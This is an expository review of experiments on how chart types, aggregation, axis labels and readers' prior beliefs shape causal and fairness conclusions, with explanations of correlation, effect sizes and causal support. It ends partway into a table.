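# How the design of charts and explanation displays changes the causal and fairness conclusions readers draw

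## How the same data can lead readers to different conclusions

A designer can present the same numbers as a sentence, a table, a pair of bars, a line or a scatter of dots, and also decides how many data points to group together and what words to put around them. Psychologists and data visualisation researchers have run experiments to find out how much these choices affect what readers conclude. Much of that work concerns whether readers conclude that one thing causes another, or that a computer model treats people fairly or unfairly.

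*Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues, 2019) presented 100 computer-generated pairs of numbers, labelled as students' breakfasts and grades, in four ways. The scatterplot had one dot per student, and the line graph had a continuous line. The bar graph divided students into two groups by how often they ate breakfast and showed each group's average grade point average (GPA, the usual American summary of school marks). The text gave the same two averages in words. Participants rated how far they agreed that students would have a higher GPA if they ate breakfast more often. Across this and three other topics, agreement with the causal claim was highest for bars and text and lower for the line and the scatterplot, although none of the displays could establish whether the relationship was causal.

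### Correlation, causation and what averages leave out

Two variables correlate when they tend to vary together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Xiong and colleagues set r at 0.6, so students who ate more breakfasts tended to have better grades, with plenty of exceptions. Causation is the stronger claim that changing one variable would change the other. A reader who decides from this data that a breakfast programme would raise grades has drawn a causal conclusion.

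A correlation without causation often comes from a confounder, a third variable that influences the other two and so makes them vary together. Some participants thought of one themselves, suggesting that organised students both get up early enough to eat breakfast and do well at school. If that fully explains the correlation, giving breakfast to the other students will not change their grades.

A third variable can also lie on the path from cause to effect, in which case it doesn't count against a causal claim. Xiong and colleagues discuss a BBC chart in which crime in London rises with temperature, and they cite the fact that more people go outside in warm weather as a reason to doubt the causal reading. This is too quick, because heat does cause crime if it brings more people outside and their presence leads to more crime.

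Aggregation, which means summarising many data points into a few groups or averages before drawing them, removes information that affects how strong a relation looks. If breakfasts eaten and grades are normally distributed with r = 0.6, and students are split into two equal halves by breakfasts eaten, about three in ten of the low-breakfast half still have above-average grades (the exact share is arccos(0.6)/π, or about 0.295). A scatterplot shows those students as dots in the upper left, but a two-bar chart of average grades doesn't show them. The bar chart makes the relation look cleaner without strengthening the case for a causal link.

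The last basic term is the encoding mark, the shape that represents a value in a chart, such as a bar, a line or a dot. *Cognitive Affordances in Visualization* (Fygenson, Padilla and Bertini, 2025) illustrates its influence with two values, A and B, which look like separate things when drawn as bars but like two moments in something continuous when joined by a line. In the breakfast example, the bar graph had both rectangles and group averages, while the scatterplot had neither. A difference in how readers interpreted the two displays could therefore come from the mark or the aggregation, so Xiong and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the two effects.

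### Explanation interfaces and two senses of fairness

Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past cases to score new ones, now inform decisions in health care, banking, hiring and criminal justice (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care*, 2023). An explanation interface is the screen, chart or text that shows a person why a model gave its output. A bank may give a customer a list of the factors behind a refused loan. A recruiter may see which qualifications counted for each applicant, a judge setting bail may see a risk score and the items that went into it, and a doctor may see a warning about a patient and the test results that triggered it.

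Many such interfaces show feature attributions, which give each input a number for how much it moved the prediction up or down, often drawn as a row of bars. Shapley values are a common kind. The breakfast problem arises here too. A long bar beside "recent loan applications" means that this input moved the model's score a lot. A reader may take it to mean that making fewer applications would make the borrower safer to lend to, but the attribution doesn't support that claim about the world.

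A model can be fair by a formula and still look unfair, or the reverse. One widely used formula, demographic parity, requires that groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. If a bank's model approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, it misses parity by 15 percentage points, whatever the reason for the gap. Gaba and colleagues apply the idea to investment returns. One of their imaginary models returned 50% to both men and women, while another returned 40% to men and 80% to women. Other formulas compare what a score means in each group (calibration) or how often the model wrongly flags people (false positive rates), and a model can pass one of these tests while failing another.

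Measured fairness depends on the model's outputs and the chosen formula, so redrawing the chart doesn't change it. Perceived fairness is how fair readers judge a model to be, as shown by what they say or choose, and it can change when the chart is redrawn. A poor display can lead people to accept a model with a wide gap between groups, or to reject one with no gap.

### Why design might matter

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the form of a display affects readers' conclusions. More than one can apply at once, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can test them.

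Chart readers learn to associate certain shapes with certain messages. In a classic experiment from *Bars and Lines* (1999), Zacks and Tversky gave 69 Stanford undergraduates a graph of two points with no subject matter, drawn either as bars or as a line, and asked for a one-sentence description. All 36 students who saw a line described a trend, while 28 of the 33 who saw bars compared two separate quantities.

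In the second experiment, the graphs showed height for either females and males or 10-year-olds and 12-year-olds. The graphs presented sex as two categories with no values in between, yet 3 of the 25 students who saw a line graph for sex described a trend. One wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is". Xiong and colleagues report this example as people getting taller as they become more Dutch, but the original graphs did not show nationality. Such descriptions of sex were rare, and the evidence is stronger when the sex and age graphs are combined. Among bar graph readers, 56 described a comparison and 2 a trend, against 31 and 17 among line graph readers, which is an odds ratio of about 15. The corresponding odds ratio for subject matter, sex against age, is about 7.

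Zacks and Tversky then reversed the task and asked 99 students to draw a graph from a sentence. Students mostly drew lines for sentences about increases, and bars more often for sentences with "greater than". Few could have been following a learned rule, since only 9 of 32 undergraduates in a separate survey knew of any convention about when to use bars or lines. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which authors begin to use bars for comparisons and lines for trends because each is slightly better suited to that purpose, readers come to rely on the pattern, and a small initial advantage becomes a convention.

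If convention is behind the causal readings too, the effect should depend on the type of chart regardless of the numbers, and should be weaker among readers who never learned the convention. A two-bar chart would be especially likely to prompt a causal reading, because scientists often report experiments with one bar for the treated group and one for the untreated. Two participants in the breakfast study mentioned "experiments" when they looked at bars, although the researchers had said the data came from surveys.

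**Ease of computing a difference.** Some conclusions need arithmetic, and some displays make the arithmetic easier. Xiong, Lee-Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning Affordances with Tables and Bar Charts*, use the example of a handgun ban. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75; among cities without one, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. A hasty reader sees 223 against 75 and decides that the ban failed. The right comparison is between rates: crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and in 16% of the others. (Whether the ban caused the difference is a further question, which the table leaves open.)

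When 230 people faced a problem of this type about a skin cream, 54.7% got it right from a table of numbers, 38.1% from bars in the same layout and 35.9% from an ordinary bar chart. With two possible answers, guessing would have scored 50%, so the bars drew many people towards the wrong one. The bars had no numerals, however, so the experiment compared exact figures with estimated ones as much as it compared tables with charts. The same paper also cites a review of 21 studies that found little systematic difference between tables and bars in the accuracy of decisions. On this account, format should matter when the answer depends on a gap or a ratio, and much less when one value is enough.

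**Salience.** Large marks catch the eye. In a bar chart of the two investment models above, the tallest bar is the 80% return that the biased model gives to women. Gaba and colleagues expected such bars to pull people towards the option with the largest profit. They expected text to make the gap between men and women more noticeable, because the numbers are side by side and easy to subtract. They also expected the size of the values to matter, because larger values produce more conspicuous bars.

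The salience and ease-of-computation explanations both predict fairer choices with text than with bars, so comparing the two formats alone cannot show which is right. Printing the numbers on the bars could help separate them. The effect should mostly disappear if readers have trouble with the subtraction, but mostly remain if the tall bar is drawing their attention.

Readers' prior beliefs about cause and effect can influence the conclusions they draw from a chart. In *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2024), 92 people rated 56 pairs of concepts from 1 (no causal relation) to 5 (a strong one) without seeing any data. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of them chose 1, and for alcohol consumption and liver disorders, 85 chose 4 or 5. A different group of 229 people then rated the same pairs while looking at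 a chart, and the first group's ratings helped predict theirs. The stronger the prior belief, the less the pattern in the chart affected the rating. Each chart type was used with only one type of data, so the study is better evidence about beliefs than about charts.

In a smaller study, *Contextualization or Rationalization*, the same group (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026) looked at which patterns people notice. They chose nine scatterplots in which five of ten testers had seen mainly a trend and the other five mainly clusters, then labelled the axes and showed the plots to 60 people online and 10 in person. With labels that most people regard as cause and effect, such as study time and grades, viewers tended to report a trend and a causal link. They reported a wider mix of patterns when the labels were ones such as travel time to school and grades. Viewers explained the picture away,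 by suggesting confounders or missing data, mainly when it clashed with what they believed.

On this account, relabelling a chart's axes should change the conclusions readers draw even though the data points stay the same, and replacing the variable names with letters should remove the effect. Design should influence conclusions most where readers' beliefs are weak or divided.

A chart may also persuade simply because it looks scientific. *Affective Visualization Design* (2023), a survey of research on emotion in data display, reports an argument by Kennedy and colleagues that clean layouts and geometric shapes give charts an "aura of objectivity". It also describes two tidy *New York Times* charts of American unemployment. One shows the rate falling under the Democrats, and the other, from a Republican point of view, shows it staying high. If a scientific look is what persuades readers,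 adding any chart to a claim should increase belief in it, even if the chart contains nothing new.

Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that trivial charts made claims about a drug more persuasive. To test whether the charts had helped people judge how well the drug worked, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts*, compared a bar chart with an extra sentence that gave the same two quantities in numerals. According to a summary from their research group, Aviz, four replications suggested that the chart did aid understanding. They could not reproduce the original result, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists theirs as the only attempt and as a failure. Of the five proposed reasons, the persuasive effect of trivial charts has the weakest experimental support.

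### How researchers measure a conclusion

Researchers can't observe a reader's conclusions directly, and every method of measuring them has a weakness. Fygenson and colleagues sort the methods in this field into four types, in which people describe a graph, draw one, select one from a set, or rate how strongly a graph conveys something. Studies of causal and fairness judgements rely mostly on ratings and descriptions, and also use choices that involve money or some other decision.

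Agreement ratings are the simplest measure. In the breakfast study, participants read a correlational sentence and then a causal one, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. Ratings are easy to compare across displays, but people who would never have thought of a cause on their own may well agree with a causal sentence when they read one. The correlational sentence also always came first, so participants may have used their rating of it as a baseline for rating the causal one.

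Free-text answers let people state conclusions in their own words, but researchers then have to interpret them. Four researchers, who did not know which display each person had seen, sorted the breakfast study's answers by whether they contained a correlational claim, a causal claim, a third variable, a comparison of groups, a direct reading of values or no conclusion. Some answers were hard to classify. For example, one participant wrote that there was "no correlation" between two variables that were clearly correlated, apparently meaning that neither caused the other. The third-variable category also included both confounders and intermediate steps in a causal chain. One participant counted there thought that Internet Explorer makes people angry and that anger leads to homicide, which is a causal explanation. A large count in that category therefore doesn't show that readers were cautious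 about causal claims.

Measuring choices comes closer to measuring behaviour. In the first experiment by Gaba and colleagues, participants played 48 rounds, each time choosing one of two models to invest with, where the fairer model had the lower average return. These choices reflect both perception and priorities, because someone who picked the biased model may have seen the bias and preferred the higher return. The money was also imaginary, and participants received $12 an hour whatever they picked. Where researchers can compute the right answer, as with the skin cream, they can also score people as correct or mistaken.

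### Effect sizes in plain words

Statistical tests show whether a difference between two displays is larger than chance would be likely to produce. With enough participants, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so studies also report effect sizes.

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose readers of a bar chart rate a causal claim 70 on average, readers of a scatterplot rate it 64, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then d is 6/20, or 0.3. If one reader is picked at random from each group, the bar-chart reader will have the higher rating about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same 6-point gap would give a d of 0.6 if ratings varied half as much, because d depends on the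 spread of ratings as well as the gap between averages.

Partial eta squared measures the effect of one factor in an experiment that varies several at once, such as the chart and the topic. It is the variation in answers that goes with that factor, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. If the choice of chart accounts for 3 units of variation and 97 remain unexplained, partial eta squared is 3/(3 + 97), or 0.03. The measure is "partial" because it leaves out variation due to the other factors, so the values for several factors can add up to more than 1, and values from experiments with different designs are hard to compare. The usual benchmarks are 0.01 for a small effect, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large. In one of the investment experiments, people picked the fairer model in 39.4% of choices made for a client and 39.1% of choices made for themselves, and the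 partial eta squared for that difference was about 0.00004.

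## Experiments in which readers rate causal claims about charts

Before drawing any charts, Xiong and colleagues wrote a correlational and a causal sentence for each of 19 pairs of variables and asked 21 people to rate how plausible each sentence was from 0 to 100. They kept four pairs that covered the range of plausibility. The average rating of the causal sentence was 91 for smoking and lung cancer, 78 for breakfast and grades, 53 for spending on sports tickets and physical fitness, and 28 for Internet Explorer use and homicides.

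### The same data in four displays

Experiment 1 had 136 participants, all US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw every topic once and every display once, and the researchers rotated the pairings so that 34 people saw each combination. The 100 data points were always the same, so the bar graphs about smoking and breakfast differed only in the words on their axes. For each display, people wrote what they concluded and why, then rated the two sentences. The researchers excluded anyone who failed simple questions about how to read the charts, so the results describe only readers who understood them.

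| Display | Average agreement with the causal sentence | Answers with a causal conclusion | Answers with a correlational conclusion | Answers that mention a third variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar graph (two groups) | 76.6 | 33.8% | 52.9% | 24.3% |
| Text (the same two groups) | 71.3 | 39.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18.4% | 75.7% | 30.2% |
| Scatterplot | 67.3 | 20.6% | 69.1% | 30.9% |

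Average ratings were 9.3 points higher out of 100 for the bar graph than for the scatterplot. Each average has a 95% confidence interval of five to six points on either side, so the small gap between the line graph and the scatterplot means little. The display had a small effect (partial eta squared of 0.026). The plausibility of the topic, or what people already thought about subjects such as cigarettes or web browsers, had a much larger one (0.274). Measured against the same unexplained variation, plausibility accounts for about 14 times as much variation as the display.

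Agreement was also well above the midpoint of 50 for every display. Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024) conclude in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* that designers can't remove the problem just by avoiding certain types of chart.

Strong agreement with a causal claim isn't always a mistake, because some claims are true, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A helpful display would lower agreement with the claim about Internet Explorer but not with the claim about smoking. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the effect of the display depended on the plausibility of the topic and found little evidence that it did (p = 0.81, partial eta squared 0.002). In this experiment, scatterplots seemed to make readers slightly less willing to agree with all four claims, but no better at telling good claims from bad. Agreement ratings have no correct value to compare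 them with, so other researchers have scored causal judgements against a computed measure of how strongly the data support a cause.

The wording of the causal sentence leaves some doubt about what people agreed with. "If more people used Internet Explorer, there would be more homicide" is a claim about the effect of a change, but a hurried reader could take it as a forecast that a place with more users will have more homicides, which a correlation does support. Xiong and colleagues used only this form of sentence, and they suggest trying more direct causal statements in future.

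The free-text answers avoid that problem because people wrote them before seeing a causal sentence about the topic. These answers also differ more sharply by display. People drew a causal conclusion in 53 of 136 answers about text and 46 of 136 about bars, compared with 28 for scatterplots and 25 for lines. After the first of their four displays, however, people knew what kind of question to expect, so only a quarter of the answers were completely unprompted.

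Some of the causal conclusions in the text condition may come from its wording rather than from the use of text. Participants read that when students eat breakfast very often their GPA is around 3.5, and when they don't it is around 3.0. "When" can suggest a condition and its result. A version such as "students who often eat breakfast have an average GPA of 3.5" would have been a cleaner test.

Thinking in groups doesn't seem to explain why bars and text stood out. Readers compared two groups in 27.9% of answers about bars, 16.2% about text, 16.2% about scatterplots and 9.6% about lines. Text and scatterplots prompted equally many group comparisons, even though text produced nearly twice as many causal conclusions. The share of answers that mentioned a third variable hardly varied between displays (p = 0.57), so seeing all 100 dots didn't prompt people to think of confounders.

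Some people knew the slogan "correlation is not causation" but not what it means. They assumed the chart was meant to show causation, remembered the slogan, and denied the correlation the chart showed. Xiong and colleagues found few answers in which people questioned the data or looked for counterexamples.

### Which variable readers take to be the cause

Every participant who drew a causal conclusion named the horizontal-axis variable as the cause and the vertical-axis variable as the effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this may be a convention of chart reading. If so, swapping the axes could reverse the conclusion.

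Their charts can't show whether readers assume that the variable on the horizontal axis is the cause, because they always put the more natural cause there. Readers can tell that smoking causes lung cancer, and not the reverse, without relying on the axes. In their 2026 study of ambiguous scatterplots, Wang and colleagues put blood pressure on the horizontal axis and alcohol consumption on the vertical in three of 36 charts. Everyone who described these charts still treated drinking as influencing blood pressure.

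So when readers have a clear belief about which variable influences the other, that belief overrides the placement of the variables on the axes. Placement may still matter for variables that readers know nothing about, such as an unfamiliar score in a bank's or hospital's software. To test this, researchers would have to label the axes with meaningless names, swap them for half the participants, and ask which variable influences which. Xiong and colleagues used meaningless names in their next two experiments but dropped the free-text question, so participants could not name a direction themselves.

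### Splitting the data into two, eight or sixteen groups

Experiment 2 varied the marks and the aggregation separately. The researchers divided the data into 2, 8 or 16 groups by the value of one variable and plotted the average of the other variable for each group, using bars, a line or dots. They replaced the topics with letters, so that participants rated claims about factors such as B and G, and told everyone that each mark summarised several people. Each of the 129 participants saw three charts, which together covered all three marks and all three numbers of groups, so about 43 people rated each of the nine charts.

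Causal agreement averaged 84.8 with two groups, 83.0 with eight and 63.7 with sixteen, a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.29). The type of mark had a much smaller effect (0.020), with dots averaging 79.4, lines 77.8 and bars 74.3. Individual charts differed considerably from these averages. This table gives each chart's causal rating, followed by its correlational rating.

| Mark | Two groups | Eight groups | Sixteen groups |
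|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 87.2 / 91.8 | 74.5 / 88.3 | 76.4 / 83.0 |
| Line | 94.4 / 96.4 | 84.9 / 93.4 | 54.1 / 64.3 |
| Bars | 72.8 / 88.8 | 89.4 / 95.3 | 60.8 / 62.2 |
| All marks | 84.8 / 92.3 | 83.0 / 92.3 | 63.7 / 69.8 |

Fewer groups consistently led to a stronger causal reading only in the line charts. Xiong and colleagues report no significant difference between the three dot versions. Among the bar charts, the one with eight bars got a causal rating of 89.4, well above those with two or sixteen. Advice to use more groups to weaken the causal reading would therefore have had the opposite effect for anyone who went from two bars to eight.

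The two-bar chart is the most puzzling case. Xiong and colleagues call it special because its causal rating in Experiment 2 (72.8) was close to the rating for two bars in Experiment 1 (76.6), and they suspect that readers associate two bars with a controlled experiment. But in Experiment 2, the other two charts with two groups rated much higher, at 87.2 for two dots and 94.4 for a line between two points. If readers saw the bars as a treated and an untreated group, they should have rated them higher than two dots showing the same averages. Perhaps readers make this association only when the chart has a real topic, since nobody can picture being treated with B. These experiments haven't shown that, though, and so far Experiment 2 counts against the idea that two bars are especially likely to suggest causation.

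The bar graph received the highest causal ratings in Experiment 1 and the lowest in Experiment 2 because the researchers compared it with different displays. In Experiment 1, the other displays were a scatterplot of individual students and a continuous line, neither of which split the data into two groups. In Experiment 2, the dots and the line showed group averages, as the bars did.

### Charts of individual people

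Experiment 3 avoided averaging, which even sixteen groups involve to some extent, by plotting two values for each of 16 people. The charts had two panels, one above the other, with each person's values lined up vertically. The researchers sorted people by one variable, so its panel rose steadily from left to right while the other went up and down. Every participant rated a version with bars, one with lines and one with dots.

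Causal agreement averaged 55.5 for dots, 52.0 for lines and 43.2 for bars, with a partial eta squared of 0.10. These are the lowest ratings in the study, and they are around the scale's neutral point. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to see a trend in bars, which fill the space below a value and leave the space above it empty, but they didn't test this.

They then compared the two experiments to measure the effect of aggregation. They say they used only the sixteen-group charts from Experiment 2, because those showed 16 values, as the charts in Experiment 3 did, and they give averages of 50.2 for Experiment 3 and 77.2 for Experiment 2. The 50.2 is correct, but 77.2 is the average of all nine charts in Experiment 2, including those with two and eight groups. Their earlier results give a sixteen-group average of 63.7, so the like-for-like gap is 13.5 points, about half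 the gap between the printed averages.

The sentence also swaps its labels, describing Experiment 3 as the one with aggregated data. With the labels corrected, the direction of the result matches the rest of the paper, in which people gave higher causal ratings to aggregated data.

Even the 13.5 points may not be due to aggregation alone. The two-panel charts were unfamiliar, and it takes more work to see a relation between two panels than in a single plot. Participants also learned that the data came from 100 people in Experiment 2 but only 16 in Experiment 3. It is reasonable to trust a smaller survey less, and doing so would lower the ratings whatever the chart looked like.

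### A stronger cause or only a stronger association

The paper's title refers to an illusion of causality, which suggests that design changes how causal a relation looks. A simpler possibility is that design changes how strong the association looks, and people who see a stronger association also agree more with a causal sentence about it. The correlational ratings can help separate the two explanations, because only the first predicts that causal ratings will change more than correlational ones.

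In Experiments 2 and 3, agreement with the causal and correlational sentences changed by almost the same amount. Agreement was lower with sixteen groups than with two, by 21.0 points for the causal sentence and 22.5 for the correlational one. In Experiment 3, agreement was higher with dots than with bars, by 12.3 points for the causal sentence and 12.2 for the correlational one. Sixteen groups and 16 individuals differed by 13.5 points on causation and 15.1 on correlation. With letters as labels, aggregation and mark type had no visible effect on causal judgements beyond their effect on how correlated the data looked.

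Readers who saw a stronger correlation in the aggregated charts were reading them correctly. Averaging cancels out much of the variation between individuals, so group averages follow the trend more closely than individuals do. For 100 normally distributed points with r = 0.6, splitting the data into 16 equal groups should produce averages with a correlation of about 0.88, and splitting it into 8 groups about 0.93. With only two groups, the averages always lie on a straight line. It would be a mistake to assume that the relation is as strong for individuals as it is for averages. The same problem arises with charts that hide the spread within groups.

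The two ratings may have moved together because, without a topic, participants read "G tends to be higher when B is higher" and "if B increased, G would increase" as nearly the same statement. They may also have used their first rating as a baseline for the second. In either case, the two experiments with letters can't show that aggregation strengthens causal judgments in particular.

Experiment 1 offers better evidence that the display affects causal judgments in particular, rather than only how strong the association seems. When the charts had real topics, the display made no significant difference to correlational ratings (p = 0.58, partial eta squared 0.005) but did affect causal ratings. However, the researchers analysed the two ratings in separate models, which doesn't show that the effects differ. A single model with both ratings would have tested that directly. The free-text answers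 also support a specific effect on causal judgments. Bars and text produced more causal conclusions and fewer correlational ones than lines and scatterplots did, which is hard to explain if people merely thought the association was stronger.

The evidence that design affects causal judgments specifically comes from the experiment with the small effect (0.026). The experiment with the large effect (0.29) can't isolate an influence on causal judgments. Together, the two results don't show that aggregation has a large effect on causal beliefs about real topics. All three experiments used a single upward trend, and Xiong and colleagues write that it is "too early to provide concrete design guidelines".

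### What readers believe before they see the chart

The topic mattered a great deal in Experiment 1, which covered only four topics. *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data* covered more, using 50 pairs of variables from ten public data sets on subjects such as the passengers of the Titanic and heart disease. It also included five absurd correlations, such as margarine consumption and the divorce rate in Maine, and one pair called Variable A and Variable B. For each pair, participants rated how much an increase in one variable would cause an increase in the other.

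For people who then saw charts, the researchers varied the strength of the pattern in five steps, from no association to a very strong one. Moving from the weakest pattern to the strongest raised the causal rating by 1.26 points on the five-point scale when prior belief in the causal link was weak (an average rating of about 2.0 without a chart), and by 1.01 points when it was strong (about 3.7). Strong prior belief therefore reduced the chart's influence by only about a fifth.

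The full statistical model, which included prior beliefs, pattern strength and chart type, explained 17% of the variation in ratings. One reason this figure is modest is that the prior for each pair of variables was the average belief of a different group of 92 people, rather than the reader's own belief. A chart about extracurricular activities and grades may have confirmed one reader's view and contradicted another's, but the model gave both readers the same prior.

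The researchers also tried to predict how far a chart would move people's ratings. They estimated that ratings shifted, on average, by 0.37 of the gap between the strength of the pattern and the strength of the prior belief. This figure needs careful interpretation because the shift and the gap are both differences from the same prior rating, so they would be somewhat related even if the charts had no influence. The researchers mention a similar problem, regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings from one group of people tend to be followed by less extreme ratings from another, with or without a chart.

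Their results on chart type partly agree with those of Xiong and colleagues. Going from no pattern to a very strong one raised causal ratings by 1.36 points for line charts, 1.19 for bar charts and 0.68 for scatterplots, so readers responded about half as much to scatterplots as to the other two. But with no pattern, scatterplots got higher causal ratings than line charts, which is a reason to doubt that scatterplots simply make people cautious. The comparison is also weak because the researchers used each chart type for a different set of variables and defined "very strong" differently for each. It meant a 45-degree slope in a line chart, one bar twice as tall as the other in a bar chart, and a nearly straight row of dots in a scatterplot, and there is no reason to think these look equally strong to a reader.

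### Accepting a pattern or explaining it away

Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how people get from a belief and a chart to a conclusion. Ratings don't show this, so the researchers used what people wrote and said about scatterplots that could be seen as either a trend or clusters. They took the labels from the list of 56 pairs, using only pairs that most people agreed had a strong causal link or none. Each of the 60 online participants described nine charts, which gave 540 main observations.

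When at least one pair of variables in the chart had a strong prior, 34% of the observations (123 of 360) used plainly causal words such as "causes" or "leads to", and 89% were about the trend. When all the priors were weak, under 3% (5 of 180) used causal words and 31% were about the trend. The rest were about clusters, outliers, the range of values or how dense the dots were. These gaps are wider than those between displays in Experiment 1, though the two teams classified answers by different rules.

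One comparison used identical dots and changed only the labels. Many people who saw a loose cloud of points labelled smoking frequency and liver disorder severity described it in causal terms, though often with a hedge, such as that smoking "may" affect the liver. When the same cloud was labelled heart rate and income, all ten people who saw it said there was no relationship. The labels changed whether people saw a correlation at all, not just whether they thought it was causal.

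Wang and colleagues describe two habits of reasoning, based mainly on the ten people who thought aloud in person. In what they call contextualization, readers accept a pattern that fits their beliefs and add details from their own knowledge. One person looking at horsepower and car prices explained the highest dots as race cars and the lowest as economy cars. In rationalization, readers look for reasons to discount a pattern that clashes with their beliefs. One participant, shown a chart in which people with more savings were a higher credit risk, suggested that wealthy savers also make riskier investments, and then that somebody might have selected the data from people who like risk. All ten did both at some point, and three went further and refused to trust a chart.

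When rationalizing, readers asked about confounders, how the data had been selected and whether there were enough points. A statistics teacher would recommend similar questions, but readers asked them selectively. They objected that how hard a student works could explain the relation between coffee and grades. The same confounder could explain part of the relation between study time and grades, but people tended to accept that chart. Together with the finding from Experiment 1 that no display prompted more talk of third variables, this suggests that conflict with prior belief does more than the choice of chart to make readers look for confounders.

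The ten people interviewed were all familiar with statistical graphs, so less experienced readers may not produce such inventive explanations. The study also left out contested topics, where people hold opposite beliefs with equal confidence. It used only scatterplots, so it doesn't show whether bar charts would have led to stronger acceptance of the causal claims.

### Follow-up studies with other displays

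A direct replication of Experiment 1 would show readers the same data under the same labels in several displays and ask for both ratings. Neither the studies of prior beliefs nor two other relevant experiments did this.

Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, had 32 people predict how one variable would change if another did. Participants were less confident in their answers with scatterplots than with bar or line charts, which the researchers say agrees with Xiong and colleagues. The support is weak because the study measured confidence in predictions rather than agreement with causal claims, and because here too each chart type showed a different kind of data.

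That study mainly tested a remedy. Every participant answered questions with three kinds of display. One showed only the group of interest, such as families with one child, and another added everyone outside that group. The third showed the group of interest with the outsiders split into a matched group, who were most similar to it on the other variables, and everyone else. With the matched group on screen, people gave more correct answers to broad "what if" questions (η² = 0.12), but they took 232 seconds on average, against 131 when they saw only the group of interest. Results for simpler predictions did not differ significantly across the three displays. The researchers checked these predictions against a held-back 5% of the data, which tests whether people can predict more data of the same kind. A good reader of correlations can do that without knowing any causes.

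In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2020) studied software that answers "why" questions about data, such as why Mississippi has a high poverty rate. The software finds a strongly correlated variable and offers it as a reason. The researchers prepared nine such answers from real data about American states. Earlier raters had found three reasonable (low employment leads to high poverty), three unreasonable (fewer deaths in car crashes lead to high maths scores) and three hard to judge. The researchers then divided 200 people into four groups. One saw only the causal claim, one also saw a scatterplot of the two variables, one saw the scatterplot with a sentence describing the correlation, and one saw all of this and a warning that correlation is not causation.

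On a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), average agreement with the unreasonable claims was −1.44 for the claim alone and −0.47 with a scatterplot. For the claims that were hard to judge, it was 0.04 for the claim alone and 0.87 with a scatterplot. These are medium to fairly large effects (Cohen's d of about 0.5 and 0.7). Xiong and colleagues found scatterplots the least suggestive of a cause, yet here they made doubtful causal claims more believable than no chart did. Advice to prefer scatterplots therefore only makes sense where the alternative is another chart of the same data.

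Part of the shift may have been reasonable, because the scatterplot gave readers evidence that the two variables were related and the claim alone did not. A strong correlation is a reason to take a causal claim a little more seriously, but it is hardly enough to make it plausible that car crashes affect maths scores.

The warning lowered agreement with the reasonable claims, from 2.13 to 1.65, but made no significant difference to the unreasonable or uncertain ones. Law and colleagues then showed everyone a scatterplot of child mortality against an unnamed variable X and asked whether the plot implied that X was a factor in the deaths. Agreement was 1.02 among people who had seen the warnings and between 1.6 and 1.9 in the other conditions, so the warning somewhat reduced the general habit of inferring causes from charts, but the average person still agreed. The researchers excluded 123 people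 for failed checks or nonsense answers to reach their sample of 200.

They repeated the experiment with another 200 people and nine reasonable answers, and neither the scatterplot nor the warning had these effects. They think people noticed the warning in the first experiment because the system had given them silly answers. If that is right, a standing note about correlation and causation will be least useful to readers of a system whose answers usually sound sensible.

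## Experiments that score causal judgements against a computed answer

Agreement ratings have no right answer, so to score readers as right or wrong, researchers first have to calculate how strongly the data support a cause. The method they use began in psychology as a theory of how people reason about causes.

### Causal support and the difference in rates

When a treatment might prevent a disease, it is easy to confuse how much difference the treatment makes with whether it makes any difference at all. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Structure and strength in causal induction*, argue that earlier theories answered only the first question.

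The simplest of those theories uses delta p, the difference between the rate of an outcome with the supposed cause and the rate without it. If 30% of treated people and 40% of untreated people fall ill, the difference is 10 percentage points. A well-established cause can have a small delta p. One published figure for smoking and lung cancer is about 0.00083. A large delta p can also arise by chance if it comes from only a few people.

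Causal support measures how strongly the data favour a treatment effect over no effect. It compares two models. In the first, the treatment does nothing, so everyone has the same disease rate. In the second, the treated and untreated rates can differ. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the second model to its probability under the first. A positive value favours an effect, a negative value favours no effect, and zero favours neither.

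Neither model specifies the disease rates, so the calculation averages over every value they could take. This penalises the more flexible model, which has two free rates. It spreads its predictions over many possible results, such as 90% ill in one group and 5% in the other, so it gives each result less probability. The calculation favours it only if it fits the data much better.

Evidence is only part of what a person should believe, because some effects are more plausible than others before any data arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, adds the two parts together on a logarithmic scale:

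log odds of an effect = log [P(data | effect) / P(data | no effect)] + log [P(effect) / P(no effect)]

The last term is the prior log odds, which is zero for someone who starts out undecided. Griffiths and Tenenbaum call the evidence term alone "causal support". The chart experiments described below include the prior term and treat all the explanations as equally likely in advance, which makes the term zero only when there are two explanations.

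A simplified example shows how this differs from delta p. Suppose that every disease rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely in advance, and that the two groups' rates are independent if the treatment works. If k of the n people in a group fall ill, the average probability of the data is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Suppose 15 of 50 treated people and 20 of 50 untreated people fall ill. The model with two rates gives (15! 35!/51!) × (20! 30!/51!), the model with one rate gives 35! 65!/101!, and the first divided by the second is about 0.40.

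| People in each group | Ill: treated, untreated | Difference in rates | Evidence | Log of the odds | Probability of a difference, starting undecided |
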